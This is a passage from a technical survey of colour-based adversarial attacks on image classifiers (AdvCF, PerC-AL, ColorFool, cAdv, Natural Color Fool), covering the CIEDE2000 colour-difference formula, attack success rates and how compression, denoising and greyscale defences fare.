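The loss is again the correct label's score minus the highest other score, and λ is 5. Gradients matter more here than they did for the hue–saturation shift, which has only two parameters. When Zhao and colleagues added pieces to this filter, random search did worse and the gradient method improved.

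On 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, ACE fooled Inception-V3, a standard classifier, 93.2 per cent of the time. ReColorAdv fooled it 79.3 per cent of the time with a limit of 16/255 and 89.2 per cent with a much looser limit. When attacks made on Inception-V3 were tested on ResNet-50, ACE succeeded on 16.4 per cent of the images that both networks had given the same label, compared with 15.6 per cent for ReColorAdv with the looser limit. These comparisons depend heavily on the settings, and ACE's first tests did not include an adversarially trained network or a study with human viewers.

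### Colour filters against robust networks

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) addressed both gaps with ACE's successor, AdvCF, in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*. AdvCF replaces ACE's penalty with a fixed range for each parameter, from 1/K to ε/K, and divides by the sum of the parameters to keep the curve between 0 and 1. With ε = 8, the steepest piece of a curve can be at most eight times as steep as the flattest. No piece can become completely flat, so the filter cannot merge a whole range of values into one.

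Zhao and colleagues considered this an advantage over ReColorAdv, because the bound directly restricts the numbers that the attack adjusts. A researcher can then widen the bound step by step and measure how the classifier responds. The difference is smaller than they suggest, since ReColorAdv also limits its stored colours directly, and only its smoothness rule is a penalty rather than a firm limit.

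They tested three CIFAR-10 networks with K = 64 and ε = 8. The table again shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Attack | Undefended | Trained on pixel attacks | Trained on AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| Pixel attack | 7.8 | 49.6 | 5.5 |
| AdvCF | 7.1 | 16.5 | 54.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 0.2 | 20.1 | 8.5 |

Pixel training raised accuracy against the filter only modestly, from 7.1 to 16.5 per cent. Training on AdvCF worked much better against AdvCF but barely helped against ReColorAdv, although both attacks recolour the whole image. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ReColorAdv makes more local changes, which would also explain why pixel training was the better defence against ReColorAdv.

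The 20.1 per cent in this table is not directly comparable with Laidlaw and Feizi's 50.6, because the networks were different and the ReColorAdv settings may have been too. Zhao and colleagues do not state the limit they used for ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10. In their ImageNet tests they set it to 0.18 in CIELUV, three times the original value. An Lp-robust model could look fairly safe from the same attack or quite vulnerable to it, depending on the limit.

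For the ImageNet comparison, they adjusted the attacks to have similar success in transfer, so that none could look better by being weaker. ReColorAdv then fooled Inception-V3 on 90.0 per cent of images and AdvCF on 88.7, so AdvCF no longer had an advantage. They also showed people pairs of altered images with the original above them, and asked which they would rather share on social media. Ten people judged each of 222 examples, and participants preferred ReColorAdv's version to AdvCF's 67 per cent of the time.

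This preference for ReColorAdv's images reversed the impression from *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, which had presented its own filtered images as smoother and more acceptable. Zhao and colleagues attribute the preference to the fact that ReColorAdv controls colour more tightly than brightness, which makes its images look like faded photographs. People still preferred AdvCF in some cases where its new colours suited the objects.

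The reliance on brightness also showed when they converted finished adversarial images to greyscale. The conversion undid colour attacks more often than pixel attacks, but ReColorAdv's images survived it better than other colour attacks' images did. The attackers had not prepared for the conversion, so greyscale had a better chance of undoing the attacks than it did in Laidlaw and Feizi's test.

Zhao and colleagues also steered AdvCF towards a familiar look by adding a term that rewards similarity to an Instagram-filtered version of the photograph. Two Instagram filters alone lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1 per cent to 86.2 and 87.8 per cent. AdvCF images in the same styles lowered it to 8.7 and 8.5 per cent, so most of the drop came from the adversarial search, not the style.

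### Other filters

Later attacks changed what the filter does or how the attacker applies it. In *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) trained a neural network to imitate ordinary edits, such as brightening shadows or sharpening detail, while fooling the classifier. Most definitions of a successful attack include confusing two dog breeds, and ImageNet has 130 labels for dogs. To cause more serious mistakes, their method sorts ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups and looks for a wrong label from a different group.

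*ALA* (2022) uses a filter to change only an image's lightness. It therefore cannot turn a frog purple, and most of its effect would remain if the image were converted to greyscale.

The simplest filter of this kind has three numbers. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes AdvColor, which converts a face image to greyscale and then multiplies the red, green and blue channels by one number each. The attacker sees only the system's final decisions and so cannot use gradients, but searching over three numbers takes few trials. The attacker then reproduces the chosen tint with coloured light from an everyday device. A curve with 64 pieces or a grid with thousands of points would be much harder to recreate with a lamp.

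## Limiting colour changes by how people see them

ReColorAdv limits how far colours may move in CIELUV, a colour space where equal distances correspond only roughly to equal visible differences. CIELAB, another colour space, has similar errors, and CIEDE2000, a colour-difference formula that CIE published in 2001, corrects many of them. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) based two attacks on this formula in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*.

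These attacks change each pixel separately, as ordinary pixel attacks do, but they are designed to make changes that people are unlikely to see rather than changes that are numerically small. They are not semantic attacks in the strict sense, because nobody could name what has changed in the picture. Like the recolouring attacks, though, they use a plausibility constraint based on colour instead of an Lp bound.

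### The CIEDE2000 formula

The formula compares two colours given in CIELAB, where a* runs from green to red and b* from blue to yellow. It converts these two axes into chroma, which is the distance from grey, and hue, which is an angle around the colour wheel. The difference between the colours is then:

ΔE = √(DL² + DC² + DH² + RT × DC × DH), where

DL = ΔL / (kL × SL)

DC = ΔC / (kC × SC)

DH = ΔH / (kH × SH)

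ΔL and ΔC are the differences in lightness and chroma. ΔH is 2√(C1 × C2) × sin(Δh/2), which turns the angle Δh between the two hues into a distance. The three k factors adjust for viewing conditions and are usually 1. Sharma, Wu and Dalal (2005), in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula*, give the weights as follows, with a bar for the average of the two colours:

SL = 1 + 0.015 × (L̄ − 50)² / √(20 + (L̄ − 50)²)

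SC = 1 + 0.045 × C̄

SH = 1 + 0.015 × C̄ × T

T = 1 + 0.32 cos(3h̄ + 6°) + 0.24 cos(2h̄) − 0.20 cos(4h̄ − 63°) − 0.17 cos(h̄ − 30°)

The formula divides each difference by its weight, so a larger weight makes the difference count for less. SL is 1 for mid-tones and rises to about 1.75 near black and white. SC is 1 for greys and about 6 for a vivid green on a screen, so the same change in chroma counts about a sixth as much on the green. For colours near grey, the formula also stretches the a* axis by up to half before computing chroma and hue.

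The last term under the square root deals with blues. In most of CIELAB, the colours that look equally different from a given colour form an ellipse that points towards grey. The ellipses for blues are tilted, and separate weights for chroma and hue cannot reproduce a tilt. The rotation factor RT can:

RT = −sin(2Δθ) × 2√(C̄⁷ / (C̄⁷ + 25⁷))

Δθ = 30° × exp(−((h̄ − 275°) / 25°)²)

CIEDE2000's rotation term, RT, is close to zero except near a hue angle of 275°. Sharma and colleagues' test data include two strong blues, (50, 2.68, −79.78) and (50, 0, −82.75) in CIELAB, which are 4.0 units apart by straight-line distance and 2.04 by CIEDE2000. Changing 2.68 to −2.68 leaves the straight-line distance at 4.0 but lowers the CIEDE2000 difference to just under 1.

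### Equal steps in RGB

Zhao and colleagues used a patch of vivid green, (15, 240, 15) on the 0-to-255 scale, to illustrate the problem with RGB distance. They added random noise of up to 15 steps to its green channel, and separately added the same noise to its blue channel. Only the noise in the green channel is visible. The first two rows below show a change of 15 to each of these two channels separately, and the third shows the same blue change applied to a mid-grey.

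| Original | Altered | RGB distance | CIELAB distance | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 240, 15) | (15, 225, 15) | 15 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| (15, 240, 15) | (15, 240, 30) | 15 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| (128, 128, 128) | (128, 128, 143) | 15 | 8.7 | 7.7 |

The green step changes lightness by 4.7 and chroma by 5.6. At this colour the formula divides lightness differences by about 1.5 and chroma differences by about 6, so nearly all of the total difference of 3.4 comes from lightness. The blue step barely affects lightness, and the formula's large divisors for vivid colours shrink the rest of the difference. On grey those divisors are close to 1, so the same blue step produces a difference sixteen times as large. According to a rule of thumb in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people cannot see a difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and notice one between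 2 and 10 at a glance.

### From pixels to a whole image

CIEDE2000 compares two colours, so an attack needs a way to combine the differences at all the pixels. Zhao and colleagues squared them, added them up and took the square root:

C2 = √(sum over all pixels of ΔE²)

Squaring makes one large difference count more than several small ones with the same sum, but it does not rule out a visible blemish. In a 299-by-299 image, a C2 of 57 could come from a difference of 0.19 at every pixel, which nobody would see, or from a difference of 5.7 at every pixel of a 10-by-10 square and no change elsewhere.

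Their first attack, PerC-C&W, modifies a well-known pixel attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The original solves this problem:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + λ × f(x′), where

f(x′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of the target label, −κ)

The first term is the squared L2 norm of the change in RGB. The second falls as the target label's score rises relative to the other labels' scores, and stops falling once the target's score is higher than all the others by at least κ. A larger κ therefore produces an image that the classifier misclassifies with more confidence. PerC-C&W replaces the first term with C2 and keeps the second.

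The number λ sets the balance between hiding the change and fooling the model. The best value differs from image to image, so the attack has to run the whole optimisation several times to find it. The second attack, PerC-AL, avoids λ by working on one goal at a time. It starts from the original image and repeats these steps:

1. If the image does not yet fool the classifier, change the pixel values in the direction that makes the target label more likely.
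2. If it does fool the classifier, change them in the direction that reduces C2.
3. Cut off any values outside the valid range, and round the rest to values that an ordinary image file can store.

The attack moves the image back and forth across the boundary between a right and a wrong answer, in smaller and smaller steps. It returns the image with the lowest C2 among those that fooled the classifier.

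### How much the attacks hide

Zhao and colleagues tested both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with full access to the target model, Inception-V3. For comparison, they also tested three pixel attacks: the original Carlini–Wagner attack; DDN, a faster method that also minimises the L2 norm; and I-FGSM, which takes repeated gradient steps within an L-infinity bound. Each attack had to produce a specified wrong label, and all five succeeded on every photograph. The table gives averages for the longest searches. The last column divides C2 by 299 to give a typical difference per pixel.

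| Attack | L2 norm (values 0 to 1) | Largest change (steps of 1/255) | C2 | Typical ΔE per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 2.51 | 1.6 | 318 | 1.06 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 | 0.38 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.6 | 112 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57 | 0.19 |

PerC-AL made a larger RGB change than DDN but halved the perceptual difference. Its C2 was already 69 after 100 steps, about what PerC-C&W reached with nine rounds of 1,000 steps.

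The perturbations are large only compared with those of attacks that minimise the L2 norm. PerC-AL's largest change is about twice the common bound of 8/255. However, a perturbation within that bound could have an L2 norm of up to 16 in an image of this size, while PerC-AL's is 1.13, because the attack changes a few pixel values a lot and most very little. Zhao and colleagues did not test it on an adversarially trained network, so its 100 per cent success rate applies only to an undefended network.

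The lower C2 is also expected, because the attacks were designed to minimise it. It shows that the optimisation worked, but only human viewers could confirm that the images look better, and Zhao and colleagues did not run a study with viewers. For the weakest perturbations the advantage may not matter much, because the Carlini–Wagner attack's typical colour difference is already well below the rule-of-thumb threshold of 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that the formula helps most when the attacker wants a confident mistake. In an untargeted test with κ = 40, C2 rose to 242 for Carlini–Wagner but only 115 for PerC-AL.

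### Surviving compression and transfer

An attacker might want a high-confidence mistake because a fragile adversarial image can stop working when someone saves it in another format. Zhao and colleagues applied two common transformations to the high-confidence images: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction, which rounds each colour value to one of fewer levels.

I-FGSM's images survived both best, but they also looked the worst. Among the other four attacks, one of the two perceptual attacks always did best. PerC-C&W always beat Carlini–Wagner, and PerC-AL consistently beat DDN. Raising κ from 20 to 40 made the images more robust overall. JPEG usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, which should weaken perturbations hidden in colour, but the perceptual attacks' perturbations probably withstood this because they were larger in RGB.

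The attacks were much less successful on other networks. Zhao and colleagues took the 767 photographs that four networks all classified correctly and tested the κ = 40 versions on the three networks that the attacks had not used. PerC-AL fooled VGG-16 on 7.2 per cent of them, GoogLeNet on 4.3 per cent and ResNet-152 on 2.4 per cent. Carlini–Wagner fooled the same networks on 5.1, 3.1 and 1.7 per cent.

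### What the formula leaves out

CIEDE2000 is a good summary of how people compare plain colour samples. Luo (2002), in *Development of colour-difference formulae*, explains that the formula's developers fitted it to four sets of judgements, covering 3,657 pairs of samples such as painted panels and textiles. Across the combined data, its predictions were off by about 33 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for CIELAB. Part of that error arises because people's judgements vary by around 10 per cent even in careful experiments.

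Those differences were typically under 5 CIELAB units. The average pixel change in Zhao and colleagues' attacks is also small, so the formula suits them better than it would suit a hue shift that turns a red car green, which changes lightness alone by 26 units. CIE's 2022 standard also excludes colours that appear to come from a light source, so the formula does not cover a lit traffic signal in a photograph.

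The samples were also large and uniform, and Luo notes that the formula has no component for spatial variation in a picture. Shuffling the pixels of the original and altered images in the same way would leave C2 unchanged. Faint speckles therefore add as much to C2 on a clear sky as on gravel, where they are much harder to see. Zhao and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying each pixel's difference by 1 − σ, where σ measures how much the colours vary in the surrounding 3-by-3 square. This moved the changes from smooth areas into textured ones. Smooth areas of dull colour remained a problem for both RGB and perceptual attacks, as one would expect from the grey row in the table of colour pairs.

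The formula also has discontinuities. It uses the average of the two hues, and when the hues are on opposite sides of the colour wheel, a tiny change can flip that average by 180 degrees. In an example from Sharma and colleagues with two near-greys, changing one b* value from 0.0010 to 0.0011 makes ΔE jump from 7.18 to 7.22. They concluded that such jumps rule out gradient-based optimisation.

Zhao and colleagues used gradients despite the jumps in CIEDE2000, and their attacks worked. A small change can reverse a hue only if the colour is close to grey, where the jumps are at most 0.012 for colours one CIELAB unit apart and 0.27 for colours up to five units apart. Sharma, Wu and colleagues (2004), in *Mathematical Discontinuities in CIEDE2000 Color Difference Computations*, found that the jumps grow sharply beyond that distance, so they are more likely to cause problems for attacks that make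 large colour changes.

### Moving colour and leaving brightness in place

People see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour, a spatial property of vision that CIEDE2000 ignores. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) exploits this difference. Its chroma-shift attack separates an image into a brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, U and V. It then gives every pixel a small displacement and takes the pixel's U and V values from the displaced position, blending the four nearest pixels. Y does not change, so outlines stay sharp while colours bleed slightly across them.

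This attack has no colour-distance penalty, Lp bound or smoothness rule. Each pixel takes its new colour from a neighbour, so areas of uniform colour hardly change, including the smooth grey regions where the perceptual attacks had trouble. But the attack needs colourful pictures, so the experiments excluded 1,467 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images for having too little colour.

On the remaining CIFAR-10 images, the chroma shift fooled a ResNet-50 98.1 per cent of the time, or 88.8 per cent when displacements had to stay below one pixel. StAdv, which warps brightness and colour together, fooled it 97.3 per cent of the time. The network's accuracy on unaltered test images was 93.7 per cent. The chroma shift still fooled a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a bound of 8/255 67 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for StAdv and 68 per cent for Carlini–Wagner.

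In the experiments, 77 people also viewed pairs of images based on ten photographs and judged whether the second was the same as the first or slightly distorted. They answered "the same" for 87 per cent of identical pairs, 78 per cent of chroma-shifted pairs and 51 per cent of StAdv pairs. The chroma shift was hard to see but not invisible. Ten photographs are too few to show how much this depends on the picture.

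Converting images to greyscale as a defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.7 to 86.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6 to 79.5 per cent on the larger photographs.

### Newer uses and a test against human vision

Researchers still use CIEDE2000 to control colour in tests of AI models. *HueManity* (2025) uses it to choose colours for dot patterns that multimodal models must read, like those in colour-blindness tests. This is close to the formula's original purpose of measuring how different two colours look. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025), which tests whether text inside an image misleads these models, also uses the formula to measure colour differences.

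Attackers have also kept the idea of accounting for human perception. *DASH* (2025) describes PerC-AL as an example of including perception in an attack's objective. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which places adversarial patches along the edges of traffic signs, penalises perceptual colour difference but adds separate penalties for extreme RGB values and saturation.

The most direct evidence on whether CIEDE2000 matches human vision counts against using it in attacks. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025) tested whether image measures give equal scores to contrasts that people see as equally strong in lightness, red–green and yellow–violet. CIEDE2000 responded much more to lightness than to colour. An attack that minimises it would therefore tend to change colour, where the formula underestimates what people see. The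 test included contrasts far larger than those the formula was built for, so the bias may be weaker for perturbations as faint as PerC-AL's.

One remedy is to start from people's judgements of whole photographs. *Measuring Perceptual Color Differences of Smartphone Photographs* (2022) introduced a set of human-rated photographs because earlier sets were small and often private. *Perceptual Color Difference Modeling Using Machine Learning and Human Similarity Judgments* (2026) models colour differences using machine learning and people's similarity judgements.

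LPIPS, the neural-network measure that Laidlaw and Feizi used, had the opposite bias in the 2025 test and exaggerated differences in colour. On CIFAR-10, images made with the chroma shift had an average LPIPS distance of 0.009 from the originals, less than half of StAdv's 0.021. This result is more convincing because LPIPS probably counts colour changes too heavily.

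## Recolouring parts of an image according to what they show

People accept a green car more readily than a green face. A colour-difference formula doesn't account for this, because it gives the same result for the same two colours whatever the picture shows. Some attacks therefore use the content of an image to decide which parts to recolour and how. They can make very large changes to a wall or an umbrella while keeping skin and sky close to the colours people expect.

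Such an attack needs a source of knowledge about which colours suit which things. ColorFool uses a short list of sensitive regions, cAdv uses a neural network that colours black-and-white photographs, and Natural Color Fool uses a library of colours from real scenes.

### ColorFool: fixed ranges for sky, water and vegetation

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) first divides the image with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 150 categories, such as wall, person or sky. It treats people, vegetation, sky and water as sensitive, because unusual colours there would attract attention, and allows any colour everywhere else.

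The attack works in CIELAB and leaves lightness alone. It adds the same shift to every pixel in a region:

(L*, a*, b*) becomes (L*, a* + α × Na, b* + α × Nb)

Na and Nb are random numbers from a range that depends on what the region shows. In the table, l and u are the region's smallest and largest existing values on the relevant axis.

| Region | Range for Na | Range for Nb | Colours after a full shift |
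|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Vegetation | −128 − l to −u | −l to 127 − u | Between green and yellow |
| Sky and water | −128 − l to −u | −128 − l to −u | Between green and blue |
| Everything else | −127 to 128 | −127 to 128 | Any |

These ranges allow large colour changes. For example, a blue sky might have a* values from −10 to −5 and b* values from −40 to −20. The attack may raise b* by up to 20, which makes the sky nearly grey, or lower a* by up to 118, which makes it a vivid turquoise. An orange sunset has positive values on both axes, so every permitted shift moves it towards green and blue.

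The factor α is n/N, where n is the current trial number and N is the maximum number of trials. Early trials therefore make small changes and later trials make larger ones, much as in the hue–saturation search. The attack is black-box and stops as soon as the predicted label changes.

On ImageNet photographs, ColorFool changed ResNet-50's prediction 91.7 per cent of the time. Without the special ranges that protect the colours of people, sky, water and vegetation, the rate was only three points higher, at 94.8 per cent. The ranges made even less difference when images made on ResNet-50 were tested on AlexNet, an older and weaker network, where the attack succeeded 59.2 per cent of the time with them and 60.8 per cent without. The hue–saturation shift transferred better, at 76.9 per cent. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to the large changes it makes everywhere, including in regions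 that matter most to the classifier.

They also attacked ResNet-110, a CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial training and an extra loss meant to keep the classes apart inside the network. ColorFool fooled it 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.4 per cent for an undefended version. BIM, the pixel attack used in the adversarial training, succeeded 96.9 per cent of the time against the undefended version and 50.0 per cent against the defended one.

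This agrees with the hue–saturation results on another adversarially trained network, but it doesn't show that the semantic ranges work, since the attack scored 99.8 per cent without them. A segmentation network built for full-size scenes may also find little sky or water in a picture 32 pixels wide, in which case ColorFool could mostly use any colour.

Shamsabadi and colleagues judged appearance with NIMA, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph. On ImageNet, ColorFool's images for ResNet-50 scored 5.24 and the originals 5.23. The version without special ranges also scored 5.24, although the paper calls its colours unrealistic. NIMA evidently does not detect the unrealistic colours that the ranges are meant to prevent, and the paper includes no study with human viewers.

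### cAdv: steering a colourisation network

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduces the attack cAdv, which changes an image's colours, and tAdv, which changes its texture. cAdv uses a colourisation network that predicts plausible colours for a greyscale photograph and accepts hints from a user. The network C takes the image's lightness L, a few patches of colour X as hints, and a mask M marking where those patches are, and returns a fully coloured picture.

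cAdv keeps the lightness and looks for hints that lead the network to a picture the classifier F gets wrong:

minimise over M and X: J(F(C(L, X, M)), t)

J is a loss that falls as F becomes more confident in the wrong label t. The attack is white-box, since it backpropagates through the classifier and then through the colourisation network, whose parameters stay fixed. The colourisation network has learned from ordinary photographs that colours tend to be even within an object and change at its edges, so its adversarial colours mostly follow this pattern.

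Some objects still need protection, because a road is nearly always grey whereas an umbrella could be any colour. Bhattad and colleagues find out which colours are safe to change from the colourisation network itself. For each pixel, it gives a probability p to every possible colour, and the attack computes the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −(sum over all colours of p × log₂ p)

If the network assigns a probability of 90 per cent to grey and 10 per cent to brown, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it assigns equal probability to four colours, the entropy is 2 bits. The attack slightly blurs the original colours, sorts them into eight clusters and calculates the average entropy of each cluster. It then takes true-colour hints from the k clusters where the network's predictions are most certain.

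Four clusters and 50 hints gave the best balance. Fewer clusters allowed more varied colours but made the pictures less realistic. Using 500 hints also led to odd colours, because it was hard for the optimisation to match so many hints while fooling the classifier. The hints are a starting point that the optimisation can later change, so cAdv favours keeping a grey road grey but doesn't guarantee it.

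cAdv with four clusters made ResNet-50 give the chosen wrong label 99.8 per cent of the time, on photographs from ten ImageNet classes that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. The hue–saturation shift succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time in the same paper, which suggests that a targeted attack gains a lot from recolouring different parts separately and from using gradients. The largest change cAdv made to a pixel value averaged 0.45 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 14 times a bound of 8/255.

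The table shows how often cAdv's images still caused a mistake after two kinds of filtering, or when given to an adversarially trained ResNet-152. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which people picked the altered image as the realistic one.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | After JPEG (%) | After 3-by-3 smoothing (%) | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 (%) | Picked as realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
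| Carlini–Wagner pixel attack | 11.5 | 14.5 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| cAdv, hints from 1 cluster | 52.3 | 50.5 | 11.6 | 0.43 |
| cAdv, hints from 4 clusters | 42.6 | 40.8 | 12.5 | 0.47 |
| cAdv, hints from 8 clusters | 38.2 | 37.7 | 10.0 | 0.48 |

The 12.5 per cent success rate against the adversarially trained network, compared with ColorFool's 99.9, reflects poor transfer more than a successful defence. ColorFool attacked the defended network directly, whereas Bhattad and colleagues made their images on ResNet-50 and then tested them on ResNet-152. An ordinary ResNet-152 resisted these transferred images about as well as the defended one, misclassifying 14.1 per cent of them.

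In the user study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an altered and an unaltered image for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. A score of 0.5 would mean they chose the altered images as often as the originals. cAdv did well by this measure. A pixel attack's score fell to 0.33 when its bound was relaxed until its largest changes averaged 0.35.

However, people's choices depended more on the subject of the image than on the attack. With four clusters, cAdv scored 0.65 for the merganser class and 0.30 for photocopiers, while the Carlini–Wagner attack scored 0.68 and 0.39. Bhattad and colleagues concluded that people favoured some classes over others. An average near 0.5 may partly reflect this preference. An image that people choose in a three-second comparison could also still look strange on closer inspection.

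### The blue road and the tench

Bhattad and colleagues also tried a cruder version of cAdv that changes the colourisation network's parameters and supplies no hints. It can produce colours that the trained network never would. The results don't look realistic and are useful mainly for what they suggest about the classifier.

In one test, the attack altered a picture of a car with the target label "tench", a kind of fish. It turned the grey road blue and tinted the rest of the scene, and the classifier labelled the picture "tench", although the car was still clearly visible. When the target was "golf cart", the attack tinted the whole image green. Golf-cart photographs usually contain a lot of grass, and Bhattad and colleagues suggest that the blue similarly resembled water around a fish.

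The optimisation often chose colours that suit the target, although it was not instructed to. This is evidence that the classifier links certain colours with certain labels. ColorFool's random search provides further evidence. Shamsabadi and colleagues ran it 500 times on each of 13 photographs, and most runs on a given photograph ended in the same wrong label.

The tench example is only one picture, and the blue may not have caused the mistake by itself. The attack also changed other colours, and a network with altered parameters could have added patterns that are harder to describe. Painting the road an even blue by hand, without optimisation, would better test whether blue itself is the cause.

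Bhattad and colleagues offer another explanation for the more realistic, hint-based attack, where the link between colours and target labels was weaker. In photographs, colour and lightness usually change together, for example at the edge of an object. Because cAdv keeps lightness fixed, it creates patches where only the colour changes. Classifiers may have seen few such patches in training and may respond to them unpredictably.

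### Natural Color Fool: borrowing colours from real scenes

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Natural Color Fool* (2022) that earlier colour attacks limited their changes too much in order to look natural. ColorFool relies on its designers' intuition about which regions are sensitive, and cAdv avoids changing colours that its network predicts with high confidence. Natural Color Fool allows large changes to the whole picture but takes the new colours from photographs.

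The photographs come from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined and named the objects. For each of 150 classes, Yuan and colleagues sort the objects into 20 groups by colour and keep one object's colour distribution from each group. To attack an image, they segment it, pick one of the 20 distributions at random for each class present, and blend the chosen distributions in proportion to the area each class covers. The blend, H, is the target for the image's overall colours.

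The attack then transforms every pixel x, written as three CIELAB values:

x′ = T(x − μ) + μH

μ is the average colour of the image and μH that of the target. T is a 3-by-3 matrix that must satisfy TΣTᵀ = ΣH. Here Σ and ΣH are the covariance matrices of the image and the target, which record how much each of the three values varies and how they vary together. Many matrices meet this condition. The Monge–Kantorovich solution is the one that moves the colours the least overall:

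T = Σ^(−1/2) × (Σ^(1/2) × ΣH × Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) × Σ^(−1/2)

With a single channel, T is the target's standard deviation divided by the image's. For example, if an image's lightness has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and the target's has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, T is 0.5. A pixel with lightness 30 then moves to 0.5 × (30 − 50) + 60 = 50.

The attack applies the same colour transformation to the whole image, although its target colours depend on what the picture shows. This makes it a functional attack in Laidlaw and Feizi's terms, because pixels that start with the same colour end up with the same colour. If the attack draws a pink palette for the sky and a dark green one for the grass, it matches the average and spread of the blended colours, but doesn't ensure that the sky turns pink.

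The search needs a substitute classifier whose gradients the attacker can compute. It has three steps:

1. Draw 50 blended targets and keep the one that brings the substitute closest to a mistake, or furthest past it.
2. Adjust the entries of T with 15 gradient steps, moving none of them by more than 0.2.
3. Repeat the process ten times with new draws and return the most damaging result.

VGG-19 misclassified 72.1 per cent of the images made using ResNet-18. It had already misclassified 11.4 per cent of the unaltered images, so the attack must have fooled it on at least 68 per cent of those it had got right. In the same test, VGG-19 misclassified 46.9 per cent of the images made by the hue–saturation shift, 40.8 per cent of those made by cAdv and 27.8 per cent of those made by ColorFool.

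Much of the attack's effect depends on the search, but natural colours cause some errors without it. In a test with Inception-v3 as the substitute, the full attack raised VGG-19's error to 57.7 per cent. The error was 42.2 per cent without the gradient steps and restarts. With a random palette chosen without using the substitute, it was 30.9 per cent, still almost 20 points above the error on unaltered images.

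Yuan and colleagues also tried the Inception-v3 images on a robust ResNeXt. Its designers had trained it on adversarial examples and added layers that smooth its internal features to remove the noise that pixel attacks cause there. It erred on 60.1 per cent of Natural Color Fool's images and 19.8 per cent of unaltered ones, while an ordinary ResNet-50 erred on 47.7 and 7.5 per cent. The attack added about 40 percentage points to both networks' error rates. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but it gives no sign that the robust training helped.

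### Why smooth colour changes survive compression and denoising

Pixel attacks often create high-frequency patterns, which are fine patterns that vary from one pixel to the next. Recolouring a wall makes a low-frequency change, because neighbouring pixels all change colour in a similar way. Filters that clean up images mostly remove high frequencies.

JPEG divides each channel of an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually rounding the finest patterns most coarsely.

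If an attack adds 30 steps, on the 0-to-255 scale, to a colour channel throughout a block, only the flat pattern changes. JPEG stores this pattern as eight times the block's average, so the stored number rises by 240. At quality 50, a standard table rounds it to the nearest multiple of 17, which keeps the average colour within about one step of what the attacker chose. If a pixel attack instead raises and lowers alternate pixels by 2 steps in an otherwise smooth block, the finest pattern gets a strength of about 13. JPEG rounds this to the nearest multiple of 99, which is zero, so the change disappears.

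A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. This removes isolated specks, but if the colour of the whole neighbourhood has shifted by 30 steps, the middle value has too. Neural networks trained to remove adversarial noise have a similar difficulty, because a smoothly recoloured wall looks like a wall of another colour and contains little that resembles noise.

Shamsabadi and colleagues used such filters to detect attacks. Their detector flags an image if filtering changes the classifier's output by more than a threshold, which they set so that 5 per cent of ordinary images are wrongly flagged. Among images made to fool a ResNet-50 scene classifier, it caught 95 per cent of images from BIM and 99 per cent of those from DeepFool, another pixel attack, but only 25 per cent of those from ColorFool.

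Yuan and colleagues passed images through several filters before VGG-19 classified them. One filter, ComDefend, is a neural network that compresses and rebuilds an image. Another, NRP, is a neural network trained to remove adversarial changes. The table gives VGG-19's error in per cent, and all the attacks used Inception-v3 as the substitute model.

| Filter | Unaltered | ColorFool | cAdv | Natural Color Fool |
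|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 31.8 | 23.4 | 57.7 |
| JPEG | 17.4 | 42.1 | 30.6 | 62.6 |
| ComDefend | 28.2 | 65.8 | 40.9 | 73.5 |
| NRP | 16.8 | 43.6 | 36.2 | 66.2 |
| Greyscale | 26.7 | 31.1 | 27.8 | 37.9 |

Yuan and colleagues found that JPEG, ComDefend and NRP made Natural Color Fool more successful. They suggest that the filters blur details the classifier needs, such as the feathers of an egret. But the filters also cause more errors on unaltered images, which accounts for most of the increase. Natural Color Fool added 46 percentage points to the error rate without a filter, 45 with JPEG or ComDefend and 49 with NRP, so the filters mostly had little effect on the attack itself.

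Greyscale conversion is the exception, cutting the error added by Natural Color Fool to 11 percentage points, by ColorFool to 4 and by cAdv to 1. ColorFool and cAdv hold lightness fixed, so removing the colour removes most of their change. But the conversion itself lowers VGG-19's accuracy so much that its total error on ColorFool's images barely falls, from 31.8 to 31.1 per cent.

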